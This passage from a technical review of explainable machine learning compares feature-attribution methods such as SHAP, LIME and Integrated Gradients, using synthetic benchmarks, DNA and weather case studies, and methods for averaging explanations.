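In Krishna and colleagues' interviews, by contrast, 88% of interviewees almost always used several methods. Part of the gap is probably because the interviewees worked with explanation tools regularly, while many genomics researchers may add an explanation to a paper that is mainly about prediction. One of the search terms for the genomics sample was "attention mechanism", which also names a common model component, so the sample may include papers whose authors had little interest in comparing explanations.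 The sample also goes back to 2010, before LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients existed.

The two studies also differ in that the interviewees described what they did at work, while Zhou and colleagues counted what researchers reported in their papers. A researcher could run four methods, publish the one with the clearest picture and be counted in the mapping as using only one. Neither study shows how often this happens, but it would matter a great deal because a researcher who tries several methods will often have quite different pictures to choose from. Zhou and colleagues found only weak agreement among the five methods they ran on DNA models themselves.

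## Tests on data and models whose true structure is known

To find out which of two conflicting explanations is right, researchers create data or a model whose feature effects they already know, run several explanation methods on it, and score each method against the known effects. If one method scored best on every such test, people could stop using the others. The tests can also show whether explanations are more often correct when they agree, which anyone who cross-checks methods has to assume.

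### Two kinds of ground truth

These tests can compare an explanation with the features the model uses or with the features that generated the data, and the two may differ. Suppose that income alone determines whether applicants repay a loan, and that home ownership coincides with high income in 95% of cases. A model that uses only home ownership predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time. A faithful explanation of this model attributes its predictions entirely to home ownership. A test based on the process that generated the data would score that explanation as completely wrong and an unfaithful one that names only income as correct.

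*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to criticise earlier benchmarks, which took the correct explanations from the data with no guarantee that the models had learned the intended features. *EXACT* (2024), which describes another benchmarking platform, defends basing them on the data, arguing that nobody can understand a model with several inputs without knowing the distribution of its training data.

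Whether an explanation should be tested against the structure of the model or of the data depends on its purpose. Someone auditing the lender needs to know that the model relies on home ownership, whatever really causes repayment. A researcher studying why people repay loans needs to know the real causes, and a faithful explanation of this model would mislead them. Researchers often confuse the two. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and judged that 42.5% of them treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. In leading business journals the share was 16%.

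### Rankings that change with the metric and the data

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark XAI-Bench. It draws features from a known distribution with adjustable correlation and calculates the outcome from a chosen formula. Because the distribution is known, researchers can calculate exactly how a trained model's expected output changes when any set of features becomes known. With real data, they could only approximate this.

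The table gives their results for a small neural network trained on non-linear data whose features have a correlation of 0.5. Besides SHAP and LIME, they tested SHAPR, a version of SHAP for correlated features; MAPLE, which combines local, global and example-based explanation; L2X, which selects features to maximize the information they share with the output; and breakDown, which selects features greedily by their effect on the output.

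| Metric | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | L2X | breakDown | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the exact Shapley values | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Correlation with the effect of removing each feature alone | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Whether the effects of adding features follow the ranking | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
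| Effect of removing the top features and retraining | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Error in predicting the effect of noise (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

SHAPR comes first on three metrics, and breakDown and MAPLE on one each. But some of this variation reflects weak metrics. On the third row, breakDown wins with a score barely above that of random numbers. On the last row, L2X comes second, although the first two rows show no correlation between its scores and the correct ones.

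Another reason SHAPR leads on the first row is that the exact Shapley values here use conditional masking, which SHAPR is designed to approximate, while SHAP normally uses marginal masking. Part of SHAP's shortfall therefore comes from a difference in definition. Liu and colleagues also provide a marginal version of the metrics.

The ranking also changed with the data and the model class. When features were independent and the data linear, most methods scored above 0.9 on the second metric. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% as the correlation between features approached 1. MAPLE held up better on two of the non-linear datasets, but did much worse at explaining a decision tree than at explaining a neural network. In another test, Liu and colleagues simulated a dataset of wine ratings and explained a decision tree trained on it. SHAPR again matched the exact Shapley values best, at 0.95,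 but had the worst score on the retraining metric, at 0.55 compared with 0.70 for random numbers.

In a more recent test of five methods on XAI-Bench, Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) also found that MAPLE outperformed the Shapley-based methods when features were highly correlated. LIME's performance fell most as the number of features grew. Correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did, so a team with strongly correlated features may gain more from removing or grouping some of them than from switching methods. Alkhonini and Fkih add that tests need to be repeated with several random seeds.

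No method performs best in every test, but some clearly perform poorly. L2X and breakDown had almost no correlation with the exact Shapley values in any of the three tests that Liu and colleagues describe in detail. Someone who thinks several methods are useful can still rule out these two for estimating Shapley values.

### Opposite results for the gradient

The plain gradient ranks first in one benchmark and last in another because the researchers defined the correct explanation differently. Agarwal and colleagues compared six methods on logistic regression models, using each model's coefficients as the correct explanation. On home-equity credit data, the rank correlation with the coefficients was 1.00 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, 0.95 for LIME, and 0.29 for SHAP and Gradient × Input. On a diabetes dataset, SHAP did no better than random scores.

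These results follow almost entirely from the definitions, because the benchmark in effect applies the model-recovery rule, which favours methods that measure sensitivity over those that measure contributions. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so it is bound to score well. Agarwal and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input, and their LIME adds a little noise to the features instead of switching them off, so both behave like the gradient here. SHAP and Gradient × Input score lower because they measure contributions.

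Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, instead treated each feature's contribution to the outcome as the correct answer. They generated outcomes by adding up separate effects of 12 features, trained 200 neural networks in each setting, and measured the correlation between each feature's scores and its true effect across 1,000 test cases. Shapley-based methods did best, and Integrated Gradients did nearly as well when the baseline was each feature's average. Gradient × Input did well on linear effects but poorly on others. For continuous features, the correlations for the gradient and SmoothGrad were scattered around zero.

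This is expected. If a feature's effect is 3x, it contributes −3, 0 and 3 at x = −1, 0 and 1, but the gradient is always 3, so it can't reflect how the contribution varies from case to case.

Koenen and Wright then used 20 features, of which only half affected the outcome, and counted how many of those ten each method ranked in its top ten. The gradient was almost perfect for linear effects and for categorical features, and it did well on non-linear effects even with little training data. Integrated Gradients, which had done so well before, was much less reliable, because a feature with an average value scores close to zero against an average baseline, however important it is in general. DeepSHAP was best for non-linear effects when there was plenty of data.

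The same researchers, using similar simulated data, therefore found that different methods did best at measuring how much a feature contributed in a particular case and at detecting whether it mattered at all. This is the best experimental support for choosing a method by task. It doesn't support running all the methods on one task, since on each task some of them were close to useless.

Koenen and Wright conclude that most methods give proportional explanations and that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. But their measure is unaffected by differences in scale or by a constant added to the scores, even though adding a constant to one feature's scores can change that feature's rank. Their data also had no interactions or correlated features, which are the two causes of disagreement in the theory of masking and interactions.

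### Agreement among methods and agreement among models

"Agreement" can refer to comparing several explanation methods on one model, as practitioners do when they cross-check, or to comparing one method's results on several models from a Rashomon set. In the loan example, one accurate model might rely on income and another on home ownership. SHAP could describe both faithfully and still rank the two features in opposite orders. Disagreement across models therefore doesn't show that any explanation is unfaithful, but it is a reason not to draw conclusions about what causes repayment.

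There is little evidence about agreement among methods. *XALIGN* (2026) concludes from its case studies that agreement makes an explanation less likely to be an artefact of one technique, but does not prove that the relationship the model learned is correct. One of the studies uses German Credit, a real dataset whose true effects are unknown. Two of the three methods it compares, TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP, both calculate Shapley values, so agreement between them mainly confirms that the calculation worked.

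Agarwal and colleagues' results show how agreement can mislead. On a linear function with a zero baseline, SHAP and Gradient × Input give the same values, but those values aren't the coefficients. Someone who wanted the coefficients and checked one method against the other could take the agreement as confirmation of a wrong answer. The benchmarks described above score each method separately and don't count how often two methods make the same mistake, so their results can't replace the invented figures in the earlier calculation of what a second flag is worth.

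*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four types of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP feature rankings on cases where all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35% of 93,510 comparisons, and averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both XGBoost (a tree ensemble) and the logistic regression rated high-risk, XGBoost put most weight on prior convictions, while the logistic regression put most on age.

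Some of the gap between model classes may come from the explanation method, since Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. With LIME on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. In a further experiment, which is the paper's central result, XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while agreement between XGBoost and logistic regression averaged only 0.37. But XGBoost with default settings does no random sampling, so changing the seed normally produces the same model.

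Thackshanaramana also proposes averaging the rank correlations between models to get a reliability score for each case. When four models had an average above 0.7, the fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. This shows that agreement among some models predicts agreement with another, but it can't show whether agreement predicts correctness, because the true effects in most of these datasets are unknown.

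### Does agreement among models predict correctness?

Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, using three levels each for the number of features, the strength of the correlations between them, the number of non-linear terms and the number of interactions. For each dataset, they searched several types of model for the most accurate one and compared its SHAP and LIME explanations with the formula that had generated the data.

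The explanations were scored on direction and strength. The direction score measured how often an explanation implied the same direction of change as the true outcome when one feature was changed, so guessing would score about 0.5. The strength score was the rank correlation between the explanation's overall ranking of features and the true ranking. SHAP and LIME both did well on average, but SHAP's strength score dropped to about 0.5 on some datasets, and LIME's direction score also dropped to about 0.5 on some, which is close to guessing. Correlated features lowered the scores most. Higher model accuracy helped, with each extra five percentage points raising SHAP's direction score by about 0.10, but it did not guarantee good explanations.

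For each dataset, Wang and colleagues then took the ten best models, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one dataset with 20 features, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh. They measured how closely the ten models agreed in their feature rankings and in their predictions, and correlated this agreement with how well the explanations matched the truth.

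| Explanation method | Type of agreement among the ten models | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with strength score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature rankings | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Feature rankings | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Agreement among models about how features rank is a good guide to whether the ranking is right. Across the datasets, it accounts for about 63% of the variation in SHAP's strength score and 48% in LIME's. It is a poor guide to the direction of a feature's effect, where the figures are 11% and 5%. If each dataset counts as one observation, LIME's correlation of 0.22 is barely distinguishable from zero. The measure of agreement ignores signs, which helps explain the weak relationship. But people often most want to know the direction, and ten models that agree on the most important feature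 give little assurance about whether it raises or lowers the outcome.

The high correlations for strength show that agreement among models is a sign that they have learned something close to the right function. They can't show that SHAP describes a function correctly, because Wang and colleagues obtained the "true" ranking for SHAP by applying SHAP to the true formula, and did the same for LIME. A fault in the method itself would affect both the "true" ranking and the model's ranking, and might go undetected. The correlations also don't show whether a match between SHAP and LIME on one model means anything.

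The link between agreement and correctness is partly logical, because if ten models give ten different rankings, at most one can be right. But all ten can agree and still be wrong, since they learned from the same data and could have picked up the same misleading substitute for the real cause. For example, if a lender's records of home ownership were more accurate than its records of income, all ten might favour home ownership even if income were the real cause. Averaging the ten models' explanations improved SHAP's direction scores slightly, but the bad cases remained.

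Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, give an example of agreement without accuracy. They trained the three best models for each of five datasets on samples of increasing size. They then compared the models' SHAP values with a consensus, the average explanation from the largest sample. On three datasets, the models moved closer to the consensus as the sample grew. With fewer than 128 cases, explanations varied so much that Poiret and colleagues advise against relying on them without further validation.

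On German Credit, however, the models' explanations were close to the consensus with very small samples, then moved away, and came back as the sample grew. Even the final models predicted barely better than chance, so someone who looked only at agreement could have trusted explanations of models that had learned almost nothing. The consensus is also an average of the same models' explanations, so convergence towards it shows that explanations become stable with more data, but they could still be wrong.

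These studies support checking whether models agree, mainly because disagreement is a warning. If equally accurate models rank features differently, a researcher should not publish any one ranking as a fact about the world.

### What synthetic data leave out

Researchers know the right answer in these tests because they wrote the formula behind the data, but a formula they can write is usually simpler than the process behind real data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge "almost certainly a gap" between the two and describe a trade-off between realism and having a known answer.

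The simplifications in these tests tend to favour the explanation methods. Agarwal and colleagues made the features in their synthetic data independent so that an accurate model would have to use the intended ones, and Koenen and Wright also used independent features. But correlation between features did more harm than any other factor Wang and colleagues varied, and more than the choice of method in Alkhonini and Fkih's tests. Good scores on independent features may therefore reveal little about how the methods perform on medical or financial records, in which many features are correlated.

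Liu and colleagues tried to make their simulated wine data resemble real data. They drew 11 features from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the real measurements, then gave each simulated wine a rating based on the most similar real wines. This method loses any pattern that a normal distribution can't represent, such as a link between two features that appears only at extreme values.

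All of these benchmarks use tables with at most a few dozen features. An image or a text has no short formula that determines its correct label, so a ranking of methods from XAI-Bench is weak evidence about which to use on a language model. In fields such as biology, researchers can sometimes use established knowledge in place of a formula, but that knowledge describes the world and is only indirect evidence of what the model uses.

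## Using domain knowledge to judge explanations

Biologists know where many proteins attach to DNA, and meteorologists know what kinds of storm produce hail. When a model makes predictions in these fields, experts can compare explanations of its predictions with what they already know. This lets them test explanation methods on real data, which has complications that synthetic data leave out. But when an explanation contradicts expert knowledge, the explanation, the model or the experts may be wrong.

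### Recommendations for biologists

Chen and colleagues describe three pitfalls in the way biologists use explanation methods:

- Relying on one method, or on a single run of it.
- Leaving the scores uninterpreted. A score for every letter of a DNA sequence, or every pixel of a cell image, means little until somebody summarises the high-scoring parts as patterns that biologists recognise.
- Presenting selected results, such as the few stretches of DNA where high scores coincide with known sites. Chen and colleagues think researchers usually do this to show their best examples, with no intention to mislead.

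To avoid the first pitfall, they recommend cross-checking several methods, as Enformer's developers did, and varying the settings of each. They also cite C.Origami, a network that predicts how DNA is organised inside the cell. Its developers compared three kinds of score and reran one with different window sizes and random seeds. The rerun score was less robust than the other two, which a single run could not have revealed.

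When methods conflict, Chen and colleagues advise checking each method's explanations against real data or expert knowledge, and doing laboratory experiments where too little is known. They describe this as assessing faithfulness, but the check measures faithfulness only if the model has learned the mechanism the experts know about. Otherwise a faithful explanation could fail the check, as with the lender's model that used home ownership in place of income.

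### A benchmark on DNA

DNA is a long string of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors attach to it and raise or lower the activity of genes. Each factor binds to a short pattern of letters, called its binding motif. The motif for the factor GATA1, for example, is usually GATA with an A or T before it and an A or G after it. A pattern this short occurs by chance about once in every 1,000 positions of random DNA, and GATA1 does not bind to many of these matches. Researchers therefore need experiments to find where a factor binds.

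Zhou and colleagues, who found that most of the genomics papers they surveyed used a single explanation method, tested five methods against such experimental records for five transcription factors. They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases because their motifs are long and clear, so any valid method should find them. They used GATA1 to test precision because its motif is short and variable. SP1 binds in DNA rich in G and C, and TBP in DNA rich in A and T, so a model might recognise their binding regions from the mix of letters without learning the motif.

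The researchers then trained three existing DNA models of different designs (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to distinguish sequences that contain a binding site from others of the same length. They used about 289,000 sequences for training and 11,500 for testing, and took all the test sequences from chromosome 9, which they left out of training. For more than 88,000 of the sequences, the UniBind database supplied the exact position of the motif.

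The five explanation methods were Integrated Gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT, in silico mutagenesis and the categorical Jacobian. In silico mutagenesis changes one letter at a time and measures how much the output changes. The categorical Jacobian measures how changing a letter affects the model's predictions about the letters at other positions.

Agreement between the methods was low. The average rank correlation was highest between in silico mutagenesis and LIME, at 0.37, and was −0.02 between Integrated Gradients and the categorical Jacobian. This is partly because rank correlation includes every letter in a sequence. Most letters lie outside the motif, and two methods may rank those almost at random even if they agree about the letters that matter. The categorical Jacobian also measures how positions depend on one another, so there was little reason to expect its scores to match the others.

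Zhou and colleagues also compared each method's top 20 positions. The closest pair, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, had about two-thirds of their top positions in common. The paper concluded that methods agreed on fewer than half, but its score, which averaged 0.49 for this pair, divides the number of positions both methods chose by the number that either chose. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions therefore score 13/27, or 0.48.

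To test faithfulness, the researchers masked letters from the highest score to the lowest and tracked the predicted probability of binding. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall sharply early on. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with a fully masked sequence and restoring the highest-scoring letters first. In silico mutagenesis caused the steepest drop on CTCF. Integrated Gradients did best on most of the factors, though its results varied a lot from sequence to sequence. Every method did badly on the masking test for SP1 and TBP, where the predicted probability stayed high until most of the sequence was masked.

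The last test was whether the explanations found the known sites. For each sequence, the researchers took the window with the highest total score, made it the same length as the motif, and measured what share of the motif it covered. These are the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3:

| Factor | Reason for choosing it | Model's accuracy | Share of the motif found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Easy case | 95% | Median above 0.5 for every method |
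| MAX | Easy case | 89% | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif | 94% | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4, and near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | DNA rich in G and C | 87% | Near 0 for most sequences, with every method |
| TBP | DNA rich in A and T | 85% | Near 0 for most sequences, with every method |

MAX did as badly as GATA1, perhaps because the core of its motif, CACGTG, is only six letters long.

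The results for SP1 and TBP may also be based on few sequences. The 88,000 figure includes training data, while Zhou and colleagues describe scoring only test sequences. If UniBind covers the same share of the test set as of the whole dataset, only about 56 sequences were scored for SP1 and 77 for TBP. That would be enough to show widespread failure but too few to rank the methods.

### Why the methods missed SP1 and TBP

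Zhou and colleagues suggest that the mix of letters in the background distorted the explanations. But the model itself may have relied on the background, in which case the explanations that missed the motif were accurate. The researchers matched sequences without binding sites to those with them by chromosome and length, but do not mention matching them by share of G and C. A model could therefore have identified many SP1 regions just from their high share of G and C.

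The masking results fit this reading. If the evidence is spread across the whole sequence, removing the top 20 letters leaves enough of it for the model to stay confident, so no ranking could do well on this test. Masking letters at random would help to show whether the explanations were better than chance. Zhou and colleagues recommend this comparison to others but don't include it when they discuss their own masking scores.

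A more direct check would be to test the model itself by scrambling only the letters of the SP1 motif, which keeps the overall mix of letters the same, and seeing whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the model isn't using the motif, and an explanation that highlighted it would be plausible but unfaithful. If the prediction falls sharply, the model does use the motif and all five methods missed it.

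So the benchmark is good evidence that these methods can't be relied on to locate binding sites, which many biologists want them to do. It is much weaker evidence about whether the methods describe the models correctly.

### Weather models

Meteorologists face the same difficulty with better-understood physics and simpler models. In *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) studied four models. Three were logistic regressions that used up to 113 features of simulated storms to predict tornadoes, severe hail and severe wind. The fourth was a random forest that used 30 features to predict whether a road surface would freeze.

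The researchers ranked each model's features in nine or ten ways, including SHAP, LIME and several forms of permutation importance. On average, two methods shared six of their top ten features, but only two or three of these had the same rank, even when ranks one place apart counted as the same. Six is still far more than expected by chance, since two random top tens from 113 features would share less than one feature on average.

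Knowledge of physics could not settle the remaining differences. For the tornado model, some forms of permutation importance ranked the north–south wind near the ground first, a method based on average effects ranked the length of the storm first, and the rest ranked rotation in the lowest two kilometres first. Flora and colleagues judged all of these rankings physically plausible. A forecaster who had used any one of the methods alone would probably have found its ranking convincing, and would have had no reason to look further.

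In the hail model, by contrast, the explanations contradicted the data on one feature, radar reflectivity (the strength of a storm's radar echo) three to five kilometres up. Hail was more common when this reflectivity was high, but the explanations showed that higher values lowered the predicted chance of hail.

The explanations described the model accurately. The model also used a second measure of reflectivity that was closely correlated with the first, and a regression can give two such features opposite effects. Suppose two measures r₁ and r₂ are nearly always equal and a model computes 3r₁ − r₂. When both rise by 1, the output rises by about 2, as the physics predicts, even though the coefficient of r₂ is negative. An expert who rejected the explanation because it seemed to contradict the physics would have rejected an accurate description of the model.

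The ranking methods also disagreed about this feature because of its compensating role. It tied for first place by median rank, but some methods put it among the least important. *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2* (2022) attributes the disagreement to what each method shuffles. Shuffling only this feature disrupts the compensation and makes the model less accurate, so the feature looks important. It looks useless when all the other features are shuffled instead, because it then has nothing to compensate for.

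Since plausibility couldn't separate the methods, Flora and colleagues tested them against predictive performance. They drew 5,000 random subsets of features, trained a new model on each, and checked whether the subsets with higher total importance gave better predictions. SHAP did well on all four datasets. SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, did worst. The test has a weakness that the researchers acknowledge: it scores explanations of the original model by the performance of thousands of other models. (Climate scientists have a guide to ranking methods too, *Finding the right XAI method* (2023).)

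Keeping only the three best methods reduced the spread of ranks for the hail model to a fifth of what three randomly chosen methods would give, but made almost no difference for the wind and road models. Removing correlated features helped more consistently. It cut the storm models to about 30 features or fewer and the road model to 11, with little loss of accuracy, and brought the methods' rankings two to ten times closer together. Some of that improvement arises only because a shorter list has fewer possible ranks.

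The top features in the original tornado model mostly described conditions near the ground, while those in the smaller model included hail size and rotation higher up. Both lists are plausible and both models predict about equally well, so neither list shows what causes tornadoes.

Experts can also use their knowledge before computing any scores. *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences* (2024), by the same team, recommends scoring related features as a group. In their earlier study, the researchers had separated features of the storm from features of its surroundings. The features of the surroundings predicted little on their own, but the models did worse without them.

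### Three readings of a conflict

An explanation that contradicts expert knowledge may be wrong. It may also accurately describe a model that relies on something it shouldn't, or point to a fact the experts didn't know. Suppose an explanation of a DNA model highlights a stretch of letters where no known factor binds. Two experiments would help distinguish these possibilities. One changes the letters in the model's input, and the other changes them in real DNA and measures binding.

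| Effect on the model's output | Effect on real binding | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than changing random letters | Not needed | The explanation is wrong |
| Large | None | The model relies on something irrelevant to binding |
| Large | Large | The experts have something to learn |

It is better to test the model before doing laboratory work, because the test takes very little effort and may make the laboratory work unnecessary. The test can mislead if the model's inputs contain the same information twice, since changing one copy may have little effect even though the model uses both.

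The word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier clearly belongs in the second row. The fat cells in Oh's diabetes example are closer to the third, but the researchers measured tissue without altering it, so the disease could still have caused the cells' position.

The hail model doesn't fit neatly into any row, because it relied on a relevant feature but had the direction of its effect backwards. Whether that is a flaw depends on how the model is used. Its predictions were good as long as the two radar measures moved together, but could go wrong in a storm where they didn't.

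### Matches that prove little

People usually examine an explanation less closely when it fits their expectations. Zhou et al. and Flora et al. both warn that this confirmation bias makes experts poor judges of explanations. Experts who investigate only the explanations that conflict with their expectations will correct some errors, but they will miss every wrong explanation that happens to fit.

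Explanations can often match domain knowledge by luck. Zhou and colleagues centred each DNA sequence on the peak of the binding signal, where motifs tend to lie. A method that always highlighted the middle of the sequence would therefore find many CTCF sites without using the model. Some of the methods' success on CTCF could have come from a similar preference, which a comparison with random scores would not detect. A rule that always picks the middle would be a better baseline.

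Selecting examples makes the problem worse. If a method finds the motif in only one sequence out of 20, a researcher who looks at 100 sequences still has an 88% chance of getting at least three good pictures, enough for a figure in a paper. Zhou and colleagues show two LIME explanations from their own results, one that lands exactly on the motif and one that misses it completely. For most of the factors, misses were far more common.

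A team with several methods might also keep the one whose explanations best fit known biology, and then cite the fit as evidence that the model has learned biology. This is circular, because the team would have kept the best-fitting one whatever the model had learned.

It is more reasonable to choose a method by testing it on cases where the answer is known and then apply it to new ones, but this assumes that success carries over. In the DNA benchmark, all five methods did reasonably well on CTCF, but all five would have misled a biologist who checked them there and then used them for SP1.

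### Safeguards

Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing a numerical criterion before looking at any explanations. For example, a team could decide that a method succeeds if its top window covers at least half the motif. Someone who looks first can choose a standard that the results already meet, such as counting a highlight near the site as a hit. Visual inspection makes this easy because a near miss looks like a success in a picture.

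The result also needs a baseline. If a motif has 10 letters and the sequence has 500, a window placed at random covers 2% of the motif on average. A median of 0.3 for GATA1 is well above that, though it would be of little use to someone who needs the exact site. For DNA, Zhou and colleagues also suggest applying the method to sequences with their letters shuffled. High scores there would suggest that the method, or the model, responds to the mix of letters rather than their order.

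Reporting results for the whole dataset makes it much harder to select only favorable examples. Chen and colleagues praise the developers of BPNet, a network that predicts where transcription factors bind, for listing all 51 motifs their analysis produced and explaining why they left some out of the final set, which lets readers disagree with particular exclusions. Chen and colleagues add that researchers shouldn't ignore high scores that contradict earlier findings, since these are also part of the result.

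When nobody knows the right answer, laboratory experiments are the best test, but most teams can afford only a few. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers tend to test the most confident predictions. They recommend choosing what to test at random from across the range of scores, registering the list in advance, and publishing failures as well as successes. A laboratory that can test 30 stretches of DNA will find false alarms by testing the 30 with the highest scores, but it must include some with low scores to find sites that the explanation missed.

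## Experiments that merge several explanations into one

Tests with known answers and comparisons with expert knowledge can rule out some explanation methods, but they rarely leave only one. Merging the explanations avoids choosing among those that remain. Averaging several models often gives better predictions than any one of them, and Rieger and Hansen (2019) applied the same idea to explanations in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*. In later experiments, a plain average of the explanations usually did better than the typical method but often did worse than the best one.

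### Putting scores on a common scale

Explanation methods produce scores of very different sizes, and a raw average mostly reflects the method with the largest scores, so researchers rescale the scores first. Rieger and Hansen make the scores in each explanation add up to 1. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, take absolute values and divide by the largest one. *MESD* (2026) divides each score by the sum of the absolute values, which keeps the signs, and then takes a weighted average of SHAP and LIME. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) transforms every explanation to the same normal distribution before averaging pixel by pixel.

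How scores are rescaled before averaging can change which feature ranks first. Suppose one method scores three features 10, 6 and 0, and another scores them 5, 10 and 10. Dividing each method's scores by its largest score gives averages of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.50, so the second feature ranks first. Dividing them by their sum instead gives averages of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20, so the first feature ranks first.

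Rescaling can also change what a score means. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, warn that subtracting the mean may reverse signs. Scores of 1, 2 and 6 become −2, −1 and 3, so two features that raised the output now seem to lower it. Taking absolute values removes the direction of each feature's effect.

Combining ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of methods using different scales, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. The Borda count gives each feature points for its position in each ranking and adds them up. Reciprocal rank fusion gives extra weight to features near the top of any list. The Kemeny–Young method chooses the ordering that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the original rankings, and the Schulze method also uses pairwise comparisons.

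Averaging is unsuitable for counterfactuals. In the earlier example of a system that approves anyone whose x is at least 1 or at most −1, a person at 0 could be approved by raising x by 1 or lowering it by 1, but the average of those two changes is no change. Pirie (2025), in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, instead ranks counterfactuals from several methods by how close they are to the original case, how few features they change and how well they agree with the others.

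### Why averaging can help

Let t be the correct attribution, e₁ to eₖ the attributions from k methods, and ē their mean. Each method's error splits into two parts:

eⱼ − t = (eⱼ − ē) + (ē − t)

Now square the length of both sides and average over the methods. The cross term disappears because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging gives

‖ē − t‖² = (1/k) Σ ‖eⱼ − t‖² − (1/k) Σ ‖eⱼ − ē‖².

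The squared error of the mean therefore equals the methods' average squared error minus their spread. This error can't exceed the methods' average, but it can exceed that of the best method. The target in both cases below is (1, 0).

| Two attributions | Their errors | Average error | Spread | Mean attribution | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.1) | 0.05 and 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 |
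| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) | 0.50 and 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.02 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.72 |

In the first case, the methods err in opposite directions, so averaging cancels most of the error. In the second, both methods give too much credit to the second feature. Averaging can't remove this shared bias, and the combined explanation is worse than the one from the better method alone.

The derivation also assumes that the methods all estimate the same t. Rieger and Hansen state that they are hypothesising a "true" explanation. But for 2a + b, the gradient's (2, 1) and Gradient × Input's (2, 5) measure different quantities, so they have no common t. Their mean has a squared error of 4 whichever of the two is the target. The formula still holds, since the average error of 8 minus the spread of 4 is 4, but the method that measures the target quantity would have had no error.

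*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats disagreement between methods as informative only if they share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a definition of the model's output when some features are unknown. These conditions are also worth checking before merging explanations. Even when they hold, an average of complete and linear methods has the same limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for each method.

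### Plain averages

Rieger and Hansen averaged the explanations from five gradient-based methods on five ImageNet classifiers. They removed parts of each image in order of importance and scored an explanation by how quickly the classifier's output fell. The average matched the best single method on one classifier and beat it on the other four by up to 3.3 points. Individual methods scored between about 67 and 86.

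They also tested whether merging explanations defends against people who imperceptibly alter an image to change its explanation but not the prediction. The merged explanations were much harder to manipulate. An alteration designed to change one method's explanation often doesn't change another's, so an attacker has to manipulate several at once.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues compared several ways of merging explanations from twelve methods on ResNet-18, using images in which annotators had outlined the objects. The plain average below uses standardised scores. Localisation is the share of images where the top-scoring pixel lies on the object, and sparseness is higher when fewer pixels receive large scores. The times exclude the time spent computing the original explanations.

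| Explanation | Faithfulness error (lower is better) | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | Localisation (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single method | 0.051 | 0.549 | 0.72 | 0.553 | – |
| Plain average | 0.023 | 0.325 | 0.79 | 0.462 | 0.11 s |
| Average weighted by stability and consistency | 0.024 | 0.249 | 0.76 | 0.526 | 48.7 s |
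| Model trained on the object outlines | 0.102 | 0.227 | 0.81 | 0.395 | 41.9 s |

On every measure, at least one individual method did better than all the merged explanations, but it was a different method each time. The plain average is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who needs acceptable results on most measures and doesn't know which method to trust. The elaborate weighting took over 400 times as long and gained little.

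The last row shows that merging can make explanations more plausible but less faithful. That scheme learns to combine explanations so that the result reproduces the outlines drawn by annotators. It located objects as well as the others did, but its faithfulness error was twice that of a typical single method. It also tended to highlight the centre of the image.

### Voting on the most important patches

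In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) tested when voting works. They ran ten explanation methods on two image classifiers, using ImageNet and three medical datasets, and merged the results into a list of the 20 most important patches in each image.

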